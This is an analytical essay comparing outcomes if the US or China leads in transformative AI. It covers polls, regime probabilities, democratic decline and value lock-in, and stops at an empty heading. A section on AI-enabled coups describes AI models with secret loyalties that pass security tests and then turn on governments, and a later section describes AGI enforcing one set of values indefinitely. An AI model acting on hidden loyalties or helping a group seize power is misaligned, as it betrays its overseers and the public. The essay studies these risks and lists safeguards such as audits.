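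Even if Anthropic wins outright, its conditions will do little to protect people in other countries. It objected only to domestic surveillance, which Amodei called "incompatible with democratic values". It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough to control them, and that objection would disappear if AI always did as it was told.

### What people in other countries think

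Few people elsewhere seem enthusiastic about either government. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports surveys by the polling firm Gallup in more than 130 countries in 2025. Median approval was 36 per cent for China's leadership and 31 per cent for America's. Median net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, was −1 for China and −15 for the United States. In 45 per cent of countries, net approval was negative for both.

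America's rating had fallen from 39 per cent the year before, and it has ranged from 30 to 49 per cent over two decades, depending largely on who was president. China's has mostly stayed in the low thirties. Gallup did these surveys before war with Iran broke out in February 2026, but Pew Research Center's newer *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found a similar pattern. It drew on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries, and the United States was more popular than China in only six of them.

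People still tend to think the US government respects its citizens' freedoms more than China's does, though the difference is shrinking. In Sweden, for example, the share who think the US government respects personal freedoms fell from 61 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2026. The United States does worst on foreign policy. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 per cent said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 per cent for China.

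But China may be more popular partly because it has had less power over distant countries. Canadians and Mexicans, who live next to the United States, prefer China, while people in Japan, India and the Philippines prefer the United States. Pakistan is an exception, since it borders China but likes it much better than the United States. If China had America's reach, more countries might feel about it as Japan, India and the Philippines do.

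Approval ratings are therefore poor evidence of which country would use overwhelming power better, though they are better evidence that neither has a mandate to use it on everyone's behalf.

### Would a secure party relax?

Some people who would prefer an American lead still think that life in China might become freer under an AI-equipped Communist Party. In their view, the party represses people because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that a revolt could not succeed, the party could safely tolerate criticism and even some protests. Tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to punish people for their opinions.

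This depends on why the party represses people. A government has a reason to suppress dissent when

p × L + I > C

where p is the chance that dissent would bring the government down, L is how much it would lose if that happened, I is how much it values obedience and conformity for their own sake, and C is the cost of repression. Obedient AI would reduce p, which favours freedom, but it would also reduce C, which favours repression.

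Suppose that p is 2 per cent, L is 1,000 and C is 15. The government represses, because pL is 20, which is more than C. Now suppose that AI reduces p to 0.1 per cent and C to 2. If I is zero, the government relaxes, because pL is now 1, which is less than C. But if I is 5, it keeps repressing, because pL + I is 6, which is more than C. When C is this low, even a mild preference for conformity is enough to sustain repression.

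The party does seem to have such a preference. A commenter in the LessWrong debate points out that Xi Jinping tells young people that hardship builds character, and has restricted video games and boy bands as decadent. Neither seems likely to threaten the government's hold on power. The party might also use AI to monitor its own members' loyalty, which is difficult for human inspectors because they have careers and friends to protect.

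Authoritarian governments have also rarely relaxed much, even when they were secure. If the party allowed criticism only because it could never change anything, people would have only limited freedom, though that would still be much better than prison. Any relaxation would probably come late, too. Victor Shih says the party worries that a rival might use AI to seize power, and while that worry lasted, the party would have strong reason to tighten its control.

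The most troubling version of the optimistic argument is that the persecution of minorities would matter less over time because they would make up a tiny share of a huge future population. The arithmetic may be right, but they would be so few partly because the government had forcibly assimilated them or kept them out of new settlements, which would be a further wrong.

### Which country would share the wealth?

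Some contributors to the LessWrong debate expect China to share the wealth from AI more widely than the United States would. One argues that most of the gains from American productivity growth over the past 50 years have gone to the very rich, and that the same would happen with the gains from AI. The Communist Party is at least officially committed to equality, and Xi has run a "Common Prosperity" campaign to reduce the gap between rich and poor.

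But Xi also opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning generous benefits that he thinks would make people lazy. In recessions, according to another commenter, his government has preferred investing in strategic industries such as aerospace and nuclear power to giving consumers more to spend. This might change if AI made China rich enough to do both, though perhaps not if Xi objects to idleness rather than expense.

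The best argument for the United States is that its people can vote. Governments now have a practical reason to keep their populations healthy and educated, because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI did all the work, this reason would largely disappear, and people without political power would have to rely on their rulers' kindness. American voters who had lost their jobs could elect a government that promised to redistribute the profits. But they might not get the money, because the companies and shareholders who owned the AI would be extremely rich and have a lot of influence over politicians.

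The two countries therefore look more evenly matched on sharing AI's benefits than on freedom. Neither argument gives people in other countries much reason to expect a share, since they can't vote in American elections and Common Prosperity isn't meant for them.

Those people might still do well, because helping them would take such a small share of the country's wealth. If the US economy grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of its output would equal everything the country produces today, which is about a third of what the rest of the world now produces. A leader who cared only a little about foreigners could make them much richer. However, both countries could already do far more for the world's poor at small cost to themselves, so greater wealth would not guarantee that they share it.

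### Which country would dominate others?

A commenter in the LessWrong debate finds American values more appealing than Chinese ones, but thinks they make it more likely that one power would dominate the whole world. In the commenter's view, Americans tend to believe that democracy is right for everyone, so an American superintelligence might treat the Taliban as a problem to solve even if they never threatened the United States. Chinese leaders might think their system was right for China and leave other countries to systems they considered inferior.

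Believing in universal rights also gives a government a reason to care about foreigners. A country that considers foreigners' suffering none of its business may leave them alone, but it may not help them either. An American lead might therefore turn out better or worse for the rest of the world than a lead by such a country, depending on whether the United States offered its values or enforced them.

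China's indifference to how others live has limits too. It has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and its treatment of Hong Kong, which it had promised a high degree of autonomy, suggests that it doesn't always keep such promises once it has the power to break them. The party regards both places as part of China, so its conduct toward them is good evidence of how it would treat Taiwan but much weaker evidence of how it would treat Brazil. Nothing in China's foreign policy supports one commenter's worry that an AI serving the party might kill everyone who isn't Han Chinese.

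Another commenter credits the United States with restraint because it has mostly let other countries run their own affairs, even when its military was far stronger than theirs. Many Latin Americans and Iraqis would dispute how often it has done so. But countries such as Germany and Japan did become rich and democratic under American protection. China has no comparable record because it has never been in that position.

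### What do the governments say they want?

American officials are open about wanting to be first. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is called "Winning the Race", and one of its aims is to have other countries use American chips and models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that officials in Washington believe the first country to develop AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. It criticises them for focusing on this while ignoring how much AI could do for people in China, for example in healthcare. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the loss of those benefits is a real harm of any policy that keeps AI from 1.4 billion people.

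China's government has also set ambitious aims, but it says less about AGI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI through every part of the economy. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them.

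*A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that there is less to worry about, because the companies building China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links, and Beijing has probably not thought through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The first point is not very reassuring, because the Chinese military can buy a civilian company's model, just as the Pentagon bought Claude. The second is a guess about what officials were thinking in 2025, though Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is consistent with it.

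Most likely, China's government wants to lead in AI and some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but Beijing has not adopted AGI as a route to world domination. This is mildly reassuring about China today. It is weaker evidence about a world in which China is first, because China would be much more likely to get there if its government had made AGI a priority. Even a government that never sought a decisive strategic advantage might use one if a domestic company produced it.

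### From present conduct to overwhelming power

A government's present conduct is a good guide to its future conduct only if the reasons for it would still apply. A government that holds back from something because it is expensive will probably do more of it once AI makes it cheap. One that acts out of fear may do less once it feels safe. If a government holds back because other countries could stop it, its restraint is little evidence of what it would do when they couldn't.

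The Chinese Communist Party would probably use obedient AI against organised opposition, since it already does so with worse tools and better ones would make this easier. The US government would probably resist limits that private companies place on the AI it uses, since it has already gone to court over such limits. Perhaps the safest prediction is that neither country would give foreigners much say, because neither does now and more power would give them less need to.

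America's restraint when it alone had nuclear weapons is weaker evidence. America had few bombs at first, and conquering and occupying the Soviet Union would have taken an enormous army. Obedient AI might remove both obstacles. China's shorter record of intervening in distant countries is also weak evidence of restraint, because until recently it had little ability to do so.

Arguments from national culture are weaker still. A 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, summarised by a contributor to the LessWrong debate, compared support for values such as free expression and gender equality in 87 countries. Japan scored higher than the United States or Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West disappeared after Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. Any reason to prefer an American lead lies in how China and the United States are governed rather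 than in what their people value.

Another contributor doubts that any of this evidence helps, because neither the American nor the Chinese system was designed for beings with godlike power, and the differences between them may be trivial by comparison. This argument is strong if AI acts on its own. It is less convincing if AI obeys, because the decisions of a few human leaders would then matter more than ever, and it would matter a lot whether anyone could overrule them.

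An American lead seems slightly better for people who live in neither country, mainly because the US government faces more opposition at home, but the uncertainty is much larger than the advantage. In the invented table, these people's score was 0.1 higher under an American lead. If the true difference could be anything from 0.1 in China's favour to 0.3 in America's, and the other scores stayed the same, the overall gap could range from 0.08 in China's favour to 0.24 in America's.

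## How much depends on who governs each country at the time?

How today's governments would use obedient AI matters only if they are still in power when it arrives. The US Constitution requires Donald Trump to leave office in January 2029, and Xi Jinping is 73. If transformative AI comes in the 2030s, other people will probably be in charge of it, perhaps under a different system of government.

A country's value term is therefore an average over the regimes it might have when transformative AI arrives or soon afterwards:

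W(c) = Σ P(r | c) × w(r)

Here r is a possible regime, P(r | c) is the chance that country c has that regime, and w(r) is how good the future would be under it. The numbers below are invented.

| Regime | Value | US | China | US, pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable government | 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Mild autocracy | 0.7 | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Cruel autocracy | 0.1 | 15% | 30% | 30% |
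| **Average** | | **0.79** | **0.55** | **0.61** |

The United States starts 0.24 ahead of China, but its lead shrinks to 0.06 in the pessimistic version, even though the estimates for China are unchanged. Three-quarters of that drop comes from the extra 15 percentage points given to cruel autocracy, because a cruel autocracy is rated 0.9 worse than an accountable government and a mild one only 0.3 worse. The estimates for the worst regimes therefore need the most care in a table like this.

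One commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* warned against confusing a regime with a state, especially in the United States, where regimes change often. The essay's author replied that American foreign policy changes much less than its presidents do, noting that both Biden and Trump firmly supported Israel. If that is right, people outside the United States have less to gain or lose from an American election than Americans do. The commenter answered that authoritarianism is mostly a domestic question and that foreign policy had also shifted recently.

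### McCluskey's eight scenarios

The most systematic attempt to think through different regimes is *Beating China to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), by the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey (2025). He assumes that the AI is transformative and obeys at least one human. He considers eight scenarios because he expects surprises like mass democracy, nationalism and the welfare state, which few experts before the industrial revolution would have predicted.

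| Scenario | Which country McCluskey would rather have first |
|---|---|
| One person rules the world through an AI | Depends on the person much more than the country |
| An AI rules, and cares about a broad group | No clear preference |
| Several projects reach superintelligence with about equal abilities | Neither, since being first brings no lasting advantage |
| An AI company becomes something like a world government, run by its shareholders | US, weakly |
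| Attack ads and foreign manipulation decide elections | China, weakly |
| Elites stop fearing strikes and revolts, and abandon democracy | US, slightly, for its culture |
| AI advice greatly improves both governments | Little difference |
| Governments hardly change | US, clearly |

In the second scenario, he thinks Western culture might make designers more likely to build an AI that cares about all sentient creatures. But the same culture is individualistic, which might make an American project less willing to compromise with outsiders.

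The shareholder scenario comes from a proposal by Nick Bostrom. McCluskey thinks the Hong Kong stock exchange has better rules than American exchanges, but he trusts American courts more to enforce the rules. Chinese rules also stop most foreigners from acquiring voting power in companies, so in this scenario a Chinese AI company would bring something close to Chinese rule of the world. McCluskey prefers American shareholders partly because he is one, which gives others no reason to agree. A better reason for people in other countries is that they could buy voting shares in an American company, though only the rich could buy many.

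McCluskey's seventh scenario is the least convincing. In it, American voters rely on AI to tell them which policies would give them what they want. China does the same, but only elite party members have a say. McCluskey expects a good result because he thinks most party members sincerely want a workers' paradise. But an accurate forecast only helps people get what they already want, so everyone outside the party elite would have to hope that the elite wanted the right things.

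He makes a similar argument about a China that conquered the world. The party's worst disaster, the famine under Mao, happened partly because officials told Mao that harvests were miraculous, and a superintelligence would have less reason to lie. This is a good argument about famines but a poor one about Xinjiang, where the government knew what it was doing.

McCluskey ends with only a minor preference for an American lead. The strength of that preference depends heavily on the probability of his last scenario, in which governments hardly change. He calls it the least likely of the eight, though he declines to predict which is the most likely. Suppose an American lead is better by 0.3 in that scenario and by an average of 0.02 in the others. The overall advantage is then about 0.03 if the last scenario has a 5 per cent chance, and about 0.13 if it has a 40 per cent chance. Someone who expects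 institutions to survive the arrival of AI could accept the rest of the essay and still strongly prefer an American lead.

He also concludes that which scenario happens matters much more than which country is first. The first table gives some support for this. In the 2024 simulation with a shared timeline, lengthening the American lead from four months to nine raised the chance of an American win by 14 percentage points. With a gap of 0.24 between the countries, that is worth about 0.03. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of being first, making it five percentage points less likely to be a cruel autocracy and five points more likely to have an accountable government is worth about the same.

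### Do leaders differ more than countries?

McCluskey says that in the scenario where one person rules, variation within each country is "dramatically larger than the difference between countries". He considers Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan fairly free of psychopathy, but he has little confidence in the current leaders of China, the United States and OpenAI. He thinks most leaders who weren't psychopaths would use near-absolute power mainly to help people.

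China's history supports part of this. Mao's policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, while Deng, who led the same party, introduced reforms that helped hundreds of millions escape poverty. But Deng also approved the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, which shows that a leader can be much better than his predecessor and still use force against people who threaten his rule.

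The country could still matter a good deal even if McCluskey is right about the variation. In the first table, the standard deviation of the regimes' values is about 0.31 in each country, more than the 0.24 gap between the averages. Yet if one regime were drawn at random for each country, the American one would be better 62 per cent of the time and the Chinese one 13 per cent. In the pessimistic version, the figures are 39 and 25 per cent. Large variation makes it harder to be confident that a particular American government would be better than a particular Chinese one, but anyone deciding years in advance has to rely on the averages.

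The claim also covers only people who already have absolute power, but one of the main differences between the countries may be how hard that power is to get. Those who get it are also unlikely to be typical of their country's leaders. Someone who overthrew an elected government would have had to break the law and betray colleagues, so they would probably be more ruthless than the average president or chief executive. This makes the one-ruler scenario worse than McCluskey suggests, whichever country it starts in.

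### How AI could end accountable government

An accountable government might build transformative AI and then lose power because of it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

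A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone, the chance that all 20 go along with it is 12 per cent. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to two, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

A company's leaders could also build secret loyalties into their AI. The company might sell the armed forces a model that passed every security test and followed orders for years, then turned on the government when its makers told it to. If engineers used that model to help build later models, it could pass the loyalty on. People who hold no public office could do this, and an election would not remove them.

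A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to an AI far better than any human at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. They could spend months winning political allies and weakening opponents, and attempt a coup only when it was almost sure to succeed.

The study recommends rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems so that no group has exclusive access. Governments could also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These precautions would be a small burden compared with the harm of a coup, but the leaders whose power they would limit are the people best placed to introduce them.

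AI might also end accountable government without a coup. McCluskey cites a leading theory that Western elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes, unrest and revolution. AI systems are unlikely to strike and military drones are unlikely to side with rebels, so elites might no longer see a reason to share power. They could keep holding elections while moving the important decisions elsewhere. But this theory is only one explanation of why democracy spread, and people who already have the vote can use it to protect themselves before their labour loses its value.

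Both countries face these dangers, but they weaken the case for an American lead because the United States has more to lose. Suppose the chances in the first table leave out AI-enabled coups, and that a coup in either country is equally likely to produce a mild or a cruel autocracy, for an average value of 0.4. If each country has a 25 per cent risk of a coup, the American advantage falls from 0.24 to 0.18. Only a very large difference in risk would reverse the advantage. If China had no risk of a coup, the American risk would have to exceed about 62 per cent.

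### What do measures of democratic decline show?

The best-known evidence that American government has become less accountable comes from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that uses ratings from more than 4,200 experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.79 in 2023. The country fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year. China scored 0.04.

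Congress accounts for much of the change. In a year, the score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, and Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The administration also dismissed inspectors general from at least 17 agencies. These officials investigate misconduct inside the government, so they might be the first to learn that a president was using AI illegally.

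Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) finds a decline using V-Dem's data and ratings from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) describes a report from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body, which put American democratic performance at its lowest in 50 years of measurement.

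Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators think the annual report overstates some of its conclusions. They object to its language and its use of averages, but their main example is the worldwide decline in democracy, and they consider the underlying data very good. The fall in the American score since 2023 is also about four times the standard deviation V-Dem gives for the 2025 score, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

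The ratings also bear on McCluskey's claim about variation. The American score has ranged from 0.85 before Trump's first term to 0.57 in 2025, a difference of 0.28. The gap between the United States and China is still 0.53. By this measure, the two countries differ about twice as much as recent American governments have differed from one another. But the index measures accountability, not cruelty. It would put both Mao and Deng near zero, so it is little help in judging which kind of autocracy China might have.

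A score of 0.57 also doesn't mean that the United States has a 57 per cent chance of accountable government when transformative AI arrives. Cutting the 60 per cent in the first table to 43 per cent, in proportion to the fall in the index, and adding half the difference to each kind of autocracy would lower the American average to 0.69 and the gap with China to 0.14. That is a reasonable guess for a pessimist, but past scores don't determine what will happen next. Nord and colleagues say that countries have reversed roughly 70 per cent of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave.

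### What if the US government took over its AI companies?

Who governs the United States matters more if the state controls the AI. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, one reader thought an obedient Chinese superintelligence might be no worse than a nationalised American one under the current administration, but would trust the heads of AI companies more than the CCP. Another doubted that those executives could keep control, suggesting that the government would have taken charge if private companies had been about to build the first nuclear bomb, and the first reader conceded the point.

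The comparison is persuasive about why a government would want to control a company it believed was about to build a weapon powerful enough to dominate the government's rivals. But the government might be able to control the company without owning it, by placing officials inside it, requiring approval for each new model or buying most of its output. The US government has already threatened to compel Anthropic under a Cold War law and has used export-control powers to suspend one of its models.

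Nationalisation would make a takeover by a chief executive less likely and a takeover by a president more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president willing to seize power would succeed 50 per cent of the time if the state owned the only advanced AI project, but 10 per cent if several private companies had comparable systems. Suppose also that the risk of a takeover by company leaders is 1 per cent with nationalisation and 5 per cent without it.

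| Chance that the president would try to seize power | Total risk if nationalised | Total risk if private |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% |

With these numbers, nationalisation is safer only if there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the president would try to seize power. The government could make nationalisation safer by giving Congress, the courts and more than one agency their own access to the AI. But nationalisation would be hard to undo, so a law that was safe under a trustworthy president would also give control of the project to whoever won the next election. In China, nationalisation would probably change less, because the party can already direct the country's companies.

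### Who will follow Xi?

China has no fixed date for changing its leader. Deng's generation introduced a two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi had it removed in 2018. He began a third term as party leader in 2022, and the next party congress is due in 2027. If he had an 8 per cent chance of leaving office each year, for any reason, the chance of a new leader within five years would be about one in three.

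A new leader could be much better or much worse. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's closest radical allies arrested. Deng then pushed Hua aside over the next few years and changed the country's direction. Few people in 1975 could have been confident of that result. A Chinese lead in the 2030s would therefore not necessarily put AI in the hands of Xi or someone like him.

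Advanced AI could make a succession in China more dangerous. If a leader died without a clear heir, whoever controlled the party's AI would have a large advantage, and rivals would have reason to act before that person could use it. The party might prevent this by dividing control among several senior officials, which would also provide something like a check on one-man rule. But a leader who feared a plot would want to keep sole control of the AI.

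### Can Americans still correct a bad choice?

The main reply to pessimism about the United States is that it has more chances than China to change course. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that the United States will get a couple of chances to change direction radically before anyone settles the long-term future, while China may get none. Another thought that voters, courts and a free press might stop someone from using early AGI to concentrate power.

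The midterm elections of November 2026 are good evidence for this. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). V-Dem's index did not yet reflect any election since 2024, because its experts reassess election quality only in election years. Nord and colleagues had worried about the midterms, partly because the Justice Department had sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records, but the president's party still lost.

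From January the new Congress can investigate the administration and refuse to fund its projects, which the last one seldom did. It cannot easily make laws against the president's wishes, because overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Trump has promised both to work with Democrats and to use his veto, according to *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026). Grossman (2026) welcomes the midterm result in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, but expects democratic decline to continue and probably get worse.

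Courts and states provide further checks. Judges blocked many parts of a 2025 order in which Trump tried to change election rules without Congress, and because the states run elections, a president can't simply take over the count. But courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and states can frustrate the federal government mainly because it needs their cooperation. A president whose AI could do the work of those officials and the states would find it easier to ignore these checks.

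Elections can also replace a good leader with a bad one. They improve leadership on average only if voters are more likely to remove bad leaders than good ones, or if regular turnover stops anyone from gathering enough power to stay in office. One contributor to the LessWrong debate blamed Trump's victories on a voting system that often picks leaders most people dislike, but admitted that Americans were unlikely to change it in time. If that is right, the same system could produce another president like him.

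Correction also takes time. Poland's democratic decline began in 2015, voters replaced the government in 2023, and by 2025 the country still had not regained its earlier democracy score. If American voters remove a bad leader in half of presidential elections, and China has a 10 per cent chance of replacing one every four years, then after two elections a bad leader has a 25 per cent chance of still being in power in the United States and an 81 per cent chance in China. The United States has no such advantage if transformative AI arrives before the first election. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, Trump and Xi will probably still be in office, and the main difference from 2025 would be a Congress with the power and a motive to ask what the president was doing with the AI.

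## How much would the leading country's values shape the distant future?

The blogger's 2024 simulation gave a Chinese-led future a fairly high value, partly because of the question of whether someone walking around Europe today would notice if Carthage had beaten Rome in the Punic Wars. If a winner's influence fades over time, a country could dominate the world for centuries and still make little difference to the distant future, when most of the people who ever live may be alive.

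After transformative AI arrives, values could lock in, converge, or drift. Under lock-in, the values that powerful people hold around the time it arrives still govern the world millions of years later. Under convergence, people who start with different values reason their way to similar conclusions, so an American-led world and a Chinese-led one end up alike. Under drift, both worlds keep changing for reasons that have little to do with where they began, and nobody in the far future could tell from the state of the world which country had led.

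The table shows how each possibility affects the gap between the countries. The numbers are invented, with the chance of avoiding catastrophe set at 90 per cent under an American lead and 85 per cent under a Chinese one.

| Possibility | Value if the US leads | Value if China leads | Survival term | Value term | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Convergence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
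| Drift | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If lock-in has a 30 per cent chance, convergence 20 per cent and drift 50 per cent, the expected gap is about 0.12, and lock-in accounts for nine-tenths of it. Convergence and drift both remove the value term, but the survival term differs between them. Avoiding extinction is worth four times as much under convergence as under drift, because under convergence the survivors eventually work out how to live well.

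Even slow drift would remove nearly all of the effect that the leading country's values have on the distant future. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* defines the persistence of an action as the time before the world's value returns to the path it would otherwise have followed. For example, a city benefits for longer from stone sculptures than from snow sculptures. Suppose the difference in value between an American-led and a Chinese-led world halves every 200 years. Added up over all time, it equals about 290 years of the original difference, which is very little in a future that lasts a million years.

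### How could values last that long?

The best-known account of the mechanism is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It defines a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run form, which used to be uncertain, has narrowed to far fewer likely possibilities. A society could therefore keep changing and still be locked in, if its early choices had ruled out most of its possible long-run outcomes.

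Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how a dominant government could enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI power over the police and the army, or builds military and police AIs that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
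3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the original goals.

Human institutions have no equivalent of the last step. American judges who disagree about what the Constitution's framers meant, for example, can't ask them.

MacAskill suggests other ways values could last. Rulers who never aged, or who copied their minds into computers, would not have to hand power to a new generation. A government could also design its future citizens, most of whom might be digital, to approve of it, so it would not need to watch or punish them. Many of the things that used to bring down governments might also stop happening. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had discovered nearly everything, and a country that dominated the world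 would have no foreign rivals.

The leaders could start with an imperfect system. If they could hold power for ten years, they could use the time to find ways of holding it for another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if each stage is safer than the last. If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first stage, and the chance halves with each stage, they have an 81 per cent chance of never losing it. If it stays at 10 per cent, they will eventually lose power, but they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, which is far longer than any government has lasted.

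All of this is speculative. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and he calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The mechanism also requires people to solve the control problem so thoroughly that an AI keeps the same goal through endless changes in its surroundings. An AI that slightly misunderstood its constitution might enforce the misunderstanding forever.

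Distance could be another obstacle. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* doubts that one culture could stay uniform across many star systems, because no message can travel faster than light. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a settlement there would wait over eight years for an answer from Earth. Each settlement could carry its own copy of the enforcing AI and would then rarely need to consult Earth. But the copies might interpret new situations differently, and they couldn't settle the disagreement quickly.

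*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* separately objects that narrowing the range of possible futures doesn't necessarily make the average one better or worse. Immortal rulers, for example, might entrench their mistakes or learn from them. This is a good reason not to treat every form of lock-in as a disaster. It is a weaker objection to someone who already has a view about which country's values would be better to preserve, though they would still have to guess which of those values would last.

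MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is far short of predicting certain lock-in, and only part of the reduction would depend on which country was ahead.

### Would anyone notice if Carthage had won?

Someone walking around Europe would almost certainly notice Rome's influence. People in Spain, France and Italy speak languages that come from Latin, and much of continental Europe's law comes from Roman law. The effects may reach well beyond Europe. *Historical Development* (Nunn 2022) describes research by La Porta and colleagues on former colonies. Those of France, Spain and Portugal, which inherited legal codes based on Roman civil law, had weaker protection for investors and less developed financial systems than former British colonies with common law. Another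 group of economists offers a different explanation, that colonial rule took different forms mainly because some places had diseases that killed European settlers.

Economists have found similar traces of much more recent events. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) combined records of slave shipments with modern surveys to test whether the slave trade had created a lasting culture of mistrust in Africa. Other studies discussed in *Persistence: a critical review* (2023) link modern attitudes towards women to whether people's ancestors used ploughs, and modern individualism to the medieval Western church.

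This kind of research is controversial. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, lists several objections, including publication bias and "p-hacking" (trying different analyses until one gives a striking result). Of 25 studies that Kelly examined, 14 reported relationships that chance alone should produce less than once in a thousand attempts. But such figures can be badly misleading if researchers treat neighbouring regions as independent, because neighbours resemble each other for many reasons. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, accepts that some findings are unsound but concludes that persistence is real. An abridged version of the critical review, also called *Persistence*, finds "moderate evidence" that families pass on long-term effects.

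The blogger's question about Carthage therefore has a clear answer, but it may be the wrong question, because the value term matters only if an early victory makes later lives predictably better or worse, not just different. Nobody knows whether Europeans would be happier today if Carthage had won. Rome's languages and laws outlasted its gladiatorial games, and that would have been hard to predict in 200 BC.

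The effects on welfare were easier to predict in some more recent cases. Korea had one culture when it split in the 1940s, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times as rich as North Koreans and much freer. The framers of the US Constitution have had a recognisable influence on American government for more than two centuries. Force can also remove a belief permanently. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the Chinese Communist Party's history suggests that values drift, since its leaders have changed their economic beliefs almost completely in less than a century.

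Most of this evidence covers decades or centuries, a very short time compared with the future in question, and comes from a world in which every ruler eventually died. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. The comparison explains why past upheaval is weak evidence against lock-in if the causes of upheaval are about to disappear, but it doesn't show that history will settle.

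### Would different starting points lead to the same place?

Convergence is the most reassuring of the three possibilities, because even a dictator might eventually work out what makes a future good and want to bring it about. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think this view is probably wrong, though they report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of early readers held it.

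People agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. They may stop agreeing once they have plenty of both and have to decide what to do with them. Someone who valued only pleasure might want to fill the galaxy with minds in constant bliss, which someone who valued achievement might consider a waste. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could drive their views apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

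The worldwide spread of liberal values could be evidence that values converge, or an accident of which countries became powerful. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first.

Their main argument is that convergence is doubtful whether or not moral questions have objectively correct answers. If such answers exist, they might seem so strange that people would refuse to act on them, even after a superintelligent adviser explained them. If not, people with different starting points have little reason to eventually agree. Rulers might also want advice only on how to achieve their existing aims, much as politicians now choose advisers who share their outlook.

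A good future might not need everyone to agree, because groups with different values can trade. If most people wanted a comfortable human civilisation in our own galaxy and a few wanted to fill distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both could get nearly everything they wanted. But this works only if somebody with power holds the values that matter. If a single ruler has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the right values, 500 independent people with the same individual odds have an over 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The 500 have to be free to disagree, so a ruling party that promoted people for sharing its ideology would benefit much less from having many members.

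### Does moral progress need a pluralist society?

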